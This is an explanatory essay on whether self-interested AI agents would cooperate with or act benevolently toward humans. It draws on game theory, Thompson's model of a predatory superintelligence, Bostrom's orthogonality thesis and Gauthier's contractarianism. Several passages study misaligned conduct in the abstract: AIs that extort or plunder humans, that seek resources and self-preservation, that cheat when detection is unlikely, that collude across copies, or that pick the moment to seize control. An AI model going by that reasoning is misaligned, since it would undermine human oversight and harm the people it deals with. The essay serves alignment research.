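# Whether cooperation and benevolence can be derived from self-interest for AI agents

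## What it would mean to derive cooperation or benevolence from self-interest

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals by taking actions with limited supervision. Researchers in AI safety, economics and philosophy have asked how very capable agents would treat humans if their designers failed to give them human values. One answer is that they would cooperate with humans out of self-interest, even if their goals had nothing to do with humans. On this view, a capable agent would notice the benefits of cooperation, such as trade and avoiding destructive fights, whatever it was trying to achieve.

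An AI agent's "self-interest" here means success at its own goals, which might be making paperclips. The agent may not value its own comfort or survival at all. Deriving cooperation or benevolence from self-interest therefore relies on instrumental rationality, which means choosing whatever best serves the goals one already has.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, defends the claim under deliberately unfavorable assumptions. His AI is far more capable than any human and gives human welfare zero weight. It wants to make paperclips, which require zinc that humans own. The AI gains more by stealing the zinc than by buying it, unless humans punish the theft. So if humans would lose more by tolerating a theft than by punishing it, the AI foresees the punishment and buys. Thompson then removes the humans' protections one at a time. He concludes that full predation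 happens only if humans cannot punish the AI, cannot leave for a rival AI, and face an AI that puts too little weight on the future.

### Three conclusions that differ

Cooperation means acting for mutual gain even though exploiting the other party would bring a larger immediate gain. A successful argument from self-interest could establish any of three conclusions. The weakest is conditional cooperation, in which the agent cooperates as long as doing so serves its goals. A stronger conclusion is that the agent acquires a lasting disposition to cooperate, and so keeps its bargains even when it would gain by breaking them. The strongest is benevolence, which means caring about another's good for its own sake, even when the agent gets nothing in return.

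Thompson's model supports conditional cooperation at most, and in some cases not even that. In one case, a single AI has humans trapped. If it steals everything, it gets a large amount S now, but people then have little reason to produce, so it gets only s in every later period. If it taxes them instead, it gets a middling amount T every period. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the AI gives the next period relative to the present one. Taxing is worth T/(1 − δ) in total and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the AI taxes if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. With invented values of 10, 6 and 2 for S, T and s, it taxes whenever δ is at least 0.5.

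Thompson calls this AI a rational autocrat. In a grimmer variant, it is a rational slave-owner that would provide healthcare and education if these raised its slaves' output. The humans do better than they would under plunder. But they receive nothing in exchange for the tax, so the AI is showing restraint rather than cooperating, and it still gives their welfare no weight.

Conditional cooperation also stops when its conditions no longer hold. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal (a goal it holds for its own sake) is to calculate digits of pi. He allows that someone might make promoting human welfare the AI's best way to get more digits. But if the AI later expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

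A lasting disposition would remove that danger for anyone it covered, and Bostrom describes how self-interest could produce one. An agent that nobody trusts misses out on good deals, so it might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. This works only if others can verify the change. An agent that keeps its word also doesn't necessarily care about people, so the disposition would not protect anyone to whom the agent had promised nothing.

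Contributors to the forum LessWrong have argued over whether a disposition to cooperate is anything more than far-sighted calculation. In the discussion of the post *Morality as "Coordination", vs "Do-Gooding"*, one commenter held that people distrust anyone who would break an agreement when it was to their advantage, so a cooperator has to place some intrinsic value on cooperation. Another replied that a sensible calculation already includes the loss of trust. That reply works for breaches that somebody will notice, but it is much weaker for those that nobody will detect, and an agent far more capable than its partners might often find opportunities for undetected breaches.

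The post contrasts morality as a tool for coordination with morality as doing what one thinks is right. Its author distinguishes harm to one's own group, harm to outsiders with whom one may want to trade, and harm to people too powerless to trade or collaborate. Self-interest gives a reason to spare the first two groups, because robbing them or lying to them loses the gains from working together. People who can neither repay kindness nor punish injury offer no such gains. A strong society might still spare them because free workers produce more than slaves, but the author thinks the reason is often empathy or principle. One commenter was more cynical and wondered how much of the campaign against slavery was one elite attacking another. He made an exception for John Laurens, an abolitionist from South Carolina whose father was a prominent slave trader and who probably stood to lose by abolition.

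The post offers no data, but its point is mostly logical. Arguments for conditional cooperation assume that each side has something to give or withhold. They don't apply to a party that has nothing to give or withhold, but benevolence would still protect it. So an agent could cooperate flawlessly with every useful partner and have no concern for anyone else.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once

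Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The prisoner's dilemma is its standard model of the temptation to exploit a partner. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, your points come first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
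| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The advantage of defecting grows with your confidence that the other player will cooperate. If you think they will cooperate with probability p, cooperating gets you 3p points on average and defecting gets you 5p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p more. The other player faces the same choice, so two players who reason well get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

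These points count only what each player gets for itself. Suppose each player also values the other's points, at a fraction w of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 1/4. Two players with w above 2/3 therefore no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, but this solves the problem by assuming benevolence at the outset. Thompson's AI has a w of zero, and anyone who hopes to derive benevolence from self-interest has to explain how w could rise above that.

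An equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches from it to cooperating drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defecting rises from 3 points to 5. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and a game can have several equilibria. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, takes an example from David Hume, in which two men sit side by side in a rowing boat with one oar each. If only one rows, the boat goes in circles. There is one equilibrium in which both row and another in which neither does, and each man's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

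All of this concerns a single round, and repeated play can change the result. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher found early on that sophisticated subjects did not simply defect when they played the game repeatedly. John Nash commented that their finding did not show defection to be irrational in a single round, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

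### Rational choice and selection

A behaviour can also spread by selection, which does not require agents to reason about their choices as the players so far have. It spreads if those who show it leave more copies than those who do not, whether by reproduction or imitation. The claim that a rational agent would choose a behaviour is therefore about the agent's goals and beliefs, while the claim that selection would spread it is about its average success and can be true even of creatures without goals or beliefs.

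The two can diverge in the prisoner's dilemma. If a large population is half cooperators and half defectors, and its members meet at random and play one round with the payoffs above, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 3. Defectors then multiply until no cooperators remain. If instead nine in ten meetings pair two members of the same type, cooperators average 2.7 points and defectors 1.4, so cooperation spreads. Yet every cooperator would still have scored more by defecting against the same partner. With this half-and-half mix, cooperators average more than defectors when more than five in seven meetings pair members of the same type.

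Skyrms argues more generally that every explanation of how cooperation evolves in a true prisoner's dilemma relies on cooperators meeting each other more often than they would by chance. Kinship can produce this correlation, but a version of Hamilton's rule, the condition under which selection favours helping relatives, follows from the correlation alone. Evolutionary models can therefore preserve strictly dominated strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* entry describes this outcome as irrational by the standards of traditional game theory.

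Selection can favour harm by a similar route. Skyrms describes a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that makes a poison that kills other strains but not itself. Making the poison lowers the strain's own reproduction. The poisoners cannot invade in a well-stirred beaker, where the bacteria mix at random, but a clump of them can take over in a petri dish, where they interact mainly with their neighbours. They do this without malice. Similarly, a bacterium could be altruistic in the biological sense without caring about anything, because biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproduction and raises another's, whatever the motive.

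Selection also doesn't always spread what rational agents would choose. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, a cooperator gets 3 points with another cooperator and 1 with a defector, while a defector gets 2 with anyone. Two rational agents who expect each other to cooperate will cooperate. But in a population whose members meet at random, cooperators do better than defectors only if they already make up more than half of it. If they make up less than half, selection eliminates them, even though everyone would be better off if all cooperated.

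An AI agent might cooperate because it works out that cooperating serves its goals, or because training and copying have favoured cooperative systems. Findings about evolved animals are evidence about what selection can produce, but not about what an agent with an arbitrary goal would choose. Likewise, a theorem about ideal reasoners is a limited guide to what training will produce.

### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

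Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent could be highly intelligent without being benevolent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something close to instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle and does not imply that every combination would be equally easy to build.

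Bostrom argues that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths fully. This is his reply to the objection that a superintelligent agent would discover such truths and be motivated by them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We may call the man irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

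In terms of the game above, the thesis allows w to be zero or high at any level of intelligence. It therefore implies that we cannot infer benevolence from intelligence, but it does not show that AI agents will lack benevolence, and it has no bearing on conditional cooperation. Agents with different final goals may still have instrumental reasons to act in the same way. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and his examples are mostly alarming: self-preservation, protecting one's present goals, and acquiring resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares try to formalize the same worry, including the possibility that a powerful system with a harmless goal could do great damage as a side effect.

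Thompson uses the same form of argument but reaches a more hopeful forecast. He argues that an agent with almost any goal will want to pursue it at the lowest cost, and that where sanctions are credible, buying zinc is the cheapest way to get it. So both sides can accept the orthogonality thesis and still disagree about how its incentives would lead an agent to act. Bostrom concedes that the incentives are less clear for an agent that may face others as powerful as itself, a case he says theorists do not yet fully understand.

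### The main positions

Thompson has the most confidence in incentives. *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (Bertino, Doshi-Velez et al., 2020) makes the milder point that cooperation can arise between self-interested agents who deal with each other repeatedly. The philosopher David Gauthier went further, arguing that a rational agent would become a constrained maximiser, disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition even when it could gain more by cheating.

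Among the sceptics, Bostrom thinks it is unsafe to rely on instrumental reasons to guarantee good conduct, and Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman argue that such reasons weaken as an agent comes to need its partners less. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they expect a superintelligence to seek resources and better technology whatever its final goals.

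Others think the outcome depends on how people build and treat AI. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a system trained to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback is unlikely to cooperate, and they want designers to build in interdependence with other actors from the start. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that stable cooperation between humans and AI is possible, but only if each side takes the other's goals into account. It argues that present development does not meet this condition, partly because AI systems have no reason to believe that humans are looking after their welfare, and humans will lose the power to enforce any bargain once AI surpasses them.

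*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models take on many different human values from their training texts, and that a truly intelligent agent would keep that variety rather than pursue one overriding goal. If so, an AI's concern for humans could come from its training data, and nobody would need to derive it from self-interest.

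## The argument from repeated dealings and reputation

A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because nothing it does there affects how anyone treats it afterwards. Most real dealings do affect how the parties are treated later. A supplier that cheats a customer may lose that customer's future orders, and other customers' orders if word gets around. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that many game theorists turn to repetition first when they explain why people cooperate more than the one-round analysis predicts. The argument requires no goodwill on either side, so it could apply even to Thompson's paperclip maker.

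### Permanent retaliation

Game theorists label the four payoffs T for the temptation to defect (5 points in the table above), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). This S and T are unrelated to the S and T in Thompson's tax example. Let m be the continuation probability, the chance that two players who have just met will meet again.

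Suppose your partner plays a strategy called grim trigger: it cooperates until you defect once, and then it defects forever. If you always cooperate, you can expect R + mR + m²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − m). If you defect now, you get T once. After that you can do no better than defect as well, so your total is T + mP/(1 − m). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − m) ≥ T + mP/(1 − m), which simplifies to m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

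With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Defecting gains you 2 points now but loses you 2 points in every later round. When m is 0.5, you expect exactly one later round, so you break even. Above 0.5, neither of two grim-trigger players can gain by switching strategy, and both cooperate in every round. The threat is also credible, because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to keep defecting, and the best reply to that is to defect.

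Impatience has the same effect as the risk that the dealings end. If δ is again the weight an agent gives the next round, cooperation requires δ times m to reach the threshold. An agent with δ at 0.5 would cheat a partner it had a 90 percent chance of meeting again. The threshold also rises with the gain from cheating. A single opportunity to take 101 points instead of 5 would tempt any player whose m was below 0.98.

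### Tit-for-tat

Under grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. This punishment is lighter, so deterring cheating requires a longer future. If you defect once against tit-for-tat, you gain T − R, or 2 points. If you then cooperate in the next round while your partner retaliates, you lose R − S, or 3 points, and mutual cooperation resumes. You therefore gain nothing by cheating if m(R − S) ≥ T − R, that is, if m is at least 2/3. At an m of 0.6, you would expect 7.5 points from always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player, but 7.8 from alternating between defection and cooperation.

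Conitzer and Oesterheld point out another weakness. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, meaning that tit-for-tat is not a best reply after every possible history. If your tit-for-tat partner defects once and you retaliate, the two of you will take turns defecting, and you will get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If you forgive the defection, you will get 3 every time. With m at 0.9, retaliating is worth about 26 points and forgiving is worth 30. A calculating player would therefore forgive, and a partner who knew this might not be deterred from defecting.

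### What the folk theorem allows

Permanent retaliation can enforce many arrangements besides steady cooperation. The players follow some agreed pattern of moves, and any departure sets off punishment. According to the folk theorem, which is a family of theorems, if the future matters enough, an equilibrium can deliver roughly any feasible average payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In this prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1 point, because a player who always defects never gets less.

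This is the best general result for anyone hoping to derive cooperation from self-interest. Purely selfish agents can achieve mutual cooperation, as well as good outcomes in many other games.

But the theorem permits bad outcomes just as readily. Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium however long the future is. Lopsided arrangements can also be equilibria. Suppose you cooperate in every round, your partner cooperates only in every second one, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. You average 1.5 points and your partner averages 4. If m is at least about 0.85, you still do better by continuing to cooperate than by defecting. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* notes that one player gets more than the other in most of the equilibria that repetition creates.

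So an AI and its human partners could have a self-enforcing relationship in which the humans get little more than they would from open conflict. The folk theorem does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach. That depends on what they expect of each other, as it did for Hume's rowers.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, so that he could see which strategies do well in practice. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each pair played 200 rounds with the payoffs used here. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport won with tit-for-tat.

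Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament. By his count he received 62 and again added a random player, which makes 63 strategies, but *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) gives the total as 64. This time the games ended at random, with the probability of another round, m, at about 0.997, so that no program could exploit a known last round. Tit-for-tat won again, although all the entrants had been able to study how it won the first time.

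His explanation was that tit-for-tat is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again, and is easy to recognise. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, emphasises the last trait: opponents can identify and predict tit-for-tat, and their best response is to cooperate. Tit-for-tat came first because it did well with a great many partners. It can never finish a match ahead, because it defects only after its partner has, but it can never finish more than 5 points behind either. When Axelrod let successful programs multiply at the expense of the others, reciprocators of this kind usually came to dominate.

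A strategy's score in a tournament depends on which other strategies have entered. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, criticize the usual practice of testing strategies against a small and somewhat arbitrary set of opponents. They ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind. The original programs are still available for this sort of testing. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes software that runs the old Fortran code directly, so nobody has to guess what an entrant meant. Tit-for-tat's victories are good evidence that a reciprocator can do well against varied opponents, but they don't establish that a clever selfish agent would always choose to reciprocate.

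### Mistakes and generosity

Axelrod's players never made a wrong move by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they start taking turns to defect and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second accident can leave both defecting. If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, the pair will eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, for an average of 2.25 points.

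*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes the champions that followed. Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections. When m is close to 1, a partner who cheats once gains 2 points and then loses 3 if generous tit-for-tat retaliates, so the partner has no reason to cheat as long as the strategy forgives at most one defection in three. The next champion, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and changes it otherwise. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. Against a permanent defector, though, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round and scores 0 in those rounds.

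### Extortion

All of these strategies are broadly cooperative, and for some time the theory seemed to be converging on good news. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a class of strategies that spoiled the picture. They called them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the algebra. A player who uses one can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. Here is an example for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

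| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extortioner cooperated, partner defected | 1/2 |
| Extortioner defected, partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, this player's average score always exceeds 1 point by three times as much as its partner's does. The partner can therefore raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. Its best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns it about 1.9 points and the extortioner 3.7, more than the extortioner would get from mutual cooperation.

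A partner that only adjusts its behaviour towards whatever raises its score will end up in this position, but one that understands what is going on can defect until the terms improve. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) argues that readers of Press and Dyson have underrated this point, since such a refusal can push the extortioner towards a fairer strategy. This works only if the extortioner is paying attention. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) recalls Press and Dyson's image of an extortioner who sets the strategy running and "goes to lunch". Against that extortioner, refusing only lowers the partner's score, from 1.9 points to 1.

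Extortion does badly in a population whose members play each other. Two extortioners hold each other to 1 point apiece, so a group of cooperators who mostly meet one another will outscore them. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) that extortionate strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies.

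Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, though, raise a case in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that may be more relevant to AI and humans. Extortion has significantly better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners no longer have to face each other. Their example is a host species that enslaves the organisms living inside it. AI systems that deal with humans on different terms than with each other would fit this case.

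People give in to extortionate programs. In the experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. When the game was long and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate programs scored higher than the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given. Perhaps people saw no point in punishing a machine to change its behavior. If so, an AI known to be inflexible would have an advantage in bargaining with humans, and a purely selfish AI would use it.

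### Reputation

Two players who never meet again may still have reason to cooperate if others find out how they behaved. Helping those who are known to help others is indirect reciprocity, and Nowak and Sigmund derived a simple rule for it. Suppose that help costs the giver c and is worth b to the recipient. Everyone gives help unless they know that the person asking has refused it to others, and they know this with probability k. Someone who gives help once and receives it once nets b − c. Someone who never gives any pays nothing, but receives help only from those who haven't heard, and so averages (1 − k)b. Helping pays better if b − c > (1 − k)b, which means that

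k > c/b.

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 4, people need to know their partners' records more than a quarter of the time for cooperation to last. This threshold doesn't depend on whether the partners will meet again, so a good enough record system can replace repeated dealings.

Records can mislead, however, because a person who rightly refuses to help a cheat will look like a cheat to anyone who sees only the refusal. Reputation can also fail abruptly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a 2015 model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection travels through a social network, so a cheat may lose partners it never wronged. As conditions in the model gradually changed, the set of players who could sustain cooperation suddenly went from everyone to no one. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that repetition is a rather brittle solution.

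### Hall and Waser on machines

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall was among the first to apply these ideas to AI. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) described moral codes as rules that spread because the societies that obeyed them prospered, even where the rules went against individuals' interests and common sense. Robot designs also evolve, much faster than animals do, so he expected robots with consciences eventually to appear and thrive. He wanted people to build consciences into machines rather than wait, because he thought evolution alone would produce many societies of AIs, most of which would die off from wasting too much time fighting each other. He expected any AI at least as smart as a human to see why it should keep its conscience.

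Hall's later work relies more on Axelrod. *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, argues that agents who can recognise each other can make cooperation an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. He thinks AIs would be better placed than humans to do this. They have no natural lifespan, so they have more future to lose and would have to hide a misdeed forever. They could also keep track of far more partners, in far more detail, and form groups of trustworthy agents on a larger scale than humans can manage.

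In a talk that shares its title with the 2000 essay, Hall compares dishonesty to a mistake that early chess programs made. A program that looked only one move ahead would take a pawn with its queen without seeing that it would then lose the queen. An agent that planned further ahead, surrounded by other intelligent agents, would see that cheating was likely to hurt it later. Hall also describes a "moral ladder". He reports that in many simulations, the strategy that takes over a population is slightly nicer than the ones it replaces, while strategies from higher up the ladder fare very badly if they are introduced at the bottom. An AI that understood this would try to be a little nicer than those around it. It could also publish the source code of its utility function (the part that ranks outcomes) to prove that it was trustworthy.

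Hall adds an argument from comparative advantage. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for all eight. You end up with goods that would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone, and Joe ends up with goods that would have taken him twelve. Hall concludes that AIs would still gain from trading with humans even if they were far more productive. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that trading is better than working alone, not that it is better than taking Joe's doohickeys or taking over his workshop.

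He also cites a 2006 World Bank survey in which natural resources made up about 2 percent of the wealth of high-income countries, and skills and institutions made up most of the rest. Plundering such a country would destroy most of its wealth. This is a better argument, and close to Thompson's, though it depends on the plunderer still needing human skills.

Mark Waser, an independent AI researcher, made the stronger claim that ethical behaviour is an attractor for goal-driven systems, a state towards which they tend to move, and that humans behave badly only through lack of foresight or intelligence (Waser 2008, *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*). The forum post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* summarises the reasoning that an agent should be ethical because this brings it help and prevents interference with its goals, and that the community should punish unethical agents, if only by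 refusing to work with them. Steve Omohundro had warned that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would seek resources as human sociopaths do. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) recalls replying that an agent with enough foresight would know how quickly this behaviour provokes others to band together against it.

In *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel found it plausible that a society of roughly equal agents that almost had ethics would come to have it. But he noted that there could be other attractors with very different properties. The folk theorem's many equilibria raise much the same difficulty. An argument that cooperation is stable once established does not show that agents starting from other conditions will reach it.

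Waser later relied less on foresight. He still expected sociability to win eventually, because he thought that many diverse minds would outperform a single immense one. But he conceded that a poorly designed AI could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem, and he wanted designers to give AIs moral emotions that they could not edit out. Hall and Waser therefore both recommended that people build in the conscience that self-interest was supposed to supply. It is still unknown whether competition would preserve that conscience. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) lists the conditions under which cooperation and alignment could be evolutionarily stable as a research topic, and treats institutions as a possible but uncertain support.

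### Whether the premises hold for AI agents

The argument assumes that the players will meet again. People often start a copy of an AI agent for one job and shut it down afterwards, so it may never meet anyone twice. Whether this matters depends on the copy's goal. A copy that wants there to be more paperclips has reason to protect the dealings of later copies, since they will be making paperclips too, but one that wants only to complete its present job has no such reason. Its m is effectively zero even if its users deal with the same lineage every day. Renaming can break up a continuing relationship, because a partner who returns under a new name looks like a stranger. Resetting is worse, because an agent whose memory has been wiped cannot retaliate. A selfish human would have no reason to keep a bargain with it, and it would have no reason to expect the human to. Outside records could restore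 the threat if the agent could consult and trust them.

Partners must also be identifiable, and renaming is the most serious threat to this. If everyone trusts newcomers, a cheat can take 5 points, change its name and take 5 points again, and no value of m will deter it. The usual defence is to distrust newcomers. If each new name must go through two rounds of mutual defection before anyone will cooperate with it, the cheat averages only about 2.3 points a round, less than the 3 that an honest player gets once established. Honest newcomers must go through the same two rounds, and lose 4 points each as a result.

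Copying creates the opposite problem, too many agents behind one name. If a thousand copies work for different owners and share a reputation, an owner whose copy cheats keeps the whole gain, while the other owners bear most of the damage to the reputation. Hall is probably right that AIs could track partners far better than people do. But software can produce new identities far more easily than people can, so the advantage depends on someone controlling who gets a name.

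The argument can hold even if others detect only a small share of cheating. Suppose that a partner notices each defection with probability d and then retaliates forever. A cheater gains 2 points at once and loses an expected 2dm/(1 − m) later, so it does not gain overall if d ≥ (1 − m)/m. This threshold is about 11 percent when m is 0.9 and about 1 percent when m is 0.99. These figures illustrate Hall's point about long horizons, which is the strongest support for his view. The weakness is that d varies from act to act. If an agent cheats only when d is close to zero, others can learn little from its general record about how it acts when detection is unlikely.

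Copying can make detection easier. If a thousand copies each run a 0.1 percent risk of exposure, the chance that at least one gets caught is about 63 percent, and its exposure might discredit them all. But copies could also cover for each other. Resetting an agent can erase its record of what it did, but investigators who have a saved copy can put that copy in the same situation and watch what it does. If an agent changes its name, people may discover the cheating and still not know whom to punish.

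Hall and Goertzel themselves doubted the premise that the agents have comparable power. Hall admitted that large differences in ability among AIs could remove the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocity, and Goertzel expected ethics within each of two very unequal classes but exploitation between them. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked Waser what happens if the AI is too powerful for the villagers to threaten. In the derivations above, a player that retaliation cannot hurt has no reason to fear it, however high m is.

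Finally, the players must not know which round will be the last. If both know that it is round 100, both will defect in it, because neither can punish the other afterwards. Since they will defect in round 100 anyway, they have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known. Hall's immortal AIs would escape this problem, but actual systems have owners who replace them, sometimes on a date announced in advance. An agent that cared about its successors' dealings could still have reason to cooperate as that date approached. An agent that expected to be able to seize what it wanted one day would choose its own last round, and its partners might not know when it was.

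## The argument that a rational agent would bind itself to cooperate

Repeated dealings give a selfish agent no reason to keep a bargain in the last round, and reputation gives it no reason when nobody will learn that it cheated. Thomas Hobbes raised this problem in *Leviathan* (1651) through a character called the Foole, who asks why anyone should keep a promise once breaking it is to their advantage. In *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, Davis pairs the Foole with Glaucon, who puts a similar challenge to Socrates in Plato's *Republic*.

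Hobbes replied to the Foole that nobody survives without confederates, and that confederates keep a promise-breaker only if they misjudge him. Since he can't count on their mistakes, breaking his word is a bad gamble even if it happens to turn out well. This is a good reply to a reckless Foole, but it is much weaker against one who can tell when he is safe, such as an AI agent that cheats only when detection is very unlikely.

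In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that a rational agent would turn itself into one that keeps its bargains, and would then keep them even when it could gain by cheating without being caught.

### The constrained maximiser

Gauthier does not assume that agents care about each other. Joe Carlsmith, who sets out the theory in two posts on his blog, Hands and Cities, notes that it is meant to work for egoists and paperclip maximisers. Mintoff divides the theory into two parts. The first is an account of morality as whatever agents would agree to if they bargained rationally from a rational starting position with perfect information. The second is an argument that complying with that agreement is rational, provided enough others are disposed to cooperate and agents know enough about each other's dispositions.

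In Gauthier's terms, a straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the best expected results for its goals. A constrained maximiser will instead play its part in a joint strategy, provided that the strategy is roughly fair and leaves the agent better off than if everyone acted separately, and that the agent expects to gain from playing its part, given what the others are likely to do. Because it must expect to gain, it defects against anyone it expects to defect.

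Gauthier wrote that someone who keeps promises only to protect a reputation "exhibits no real constraint". Real constraint matters when one player moves first. Suppose you cooperate and your partner sees this before choosing. A straightforward maximiser now gains by defecting. If you can tell that your partner is one, you won't cooperate in the first place, and you both miss the benefits of cooperating. A constrained maximiser would still cooperate after seeing you do so, which makes it safe for you to go first.

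Gauthier judges fairness by comparing how much each side gives up. Carlsmith illustrates this with two players who each have a button for taking and a button for giving. Taking earns the presser one happy day. If you give, your partner gets two days, and if your partner gives, you get three. If both take, each gets one day. If the players mix the two buttons, you could gain at most 2.5 days over that outcome without leaving your partner worse off than under it, and your partner could gain at most 1.67. Gauthier wants to minimize the largest share of its maximum gain that either player gives up, so each gets two thirds of that maximum. You end up with an average of about 2.67 days and your partner with 2.11. Carlsmith says that your partner would give 83 percent of the time, but these averages require you to always give and your partner to give 89 percent of the time.

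### When constraint pays

Gauthier assumed that agents are "translucent", meaning that others can identify their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) states the central argument that people are more likely to take you for a constrained maximiser if you are one, and that those they take for constrained maximisers get more offers of cooperation.

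Gauthier also gave a numerical version. Suppose an agent gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for no cooperation and 0 for being exploited. Let r be the share of constrained agents in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a cheat fools a constrained agent and exploits it.

Everyone starts from 1/3. A constrained agent meets another with probability r, and if they recognise each other it gains a further 1/3. It meets a cheat with probability 1 − r, and if the cheat fools it, it loses 1/3. On average it gets

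1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A cheat profits only when it meets a constrained agent and fools it, which raises its payoff from 1/3 to 1. On average it gets

1/3 + 2rq/3.

Constraint therefore pays if rp exceeds 2rq + (1 − r)q, which simplifies to

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

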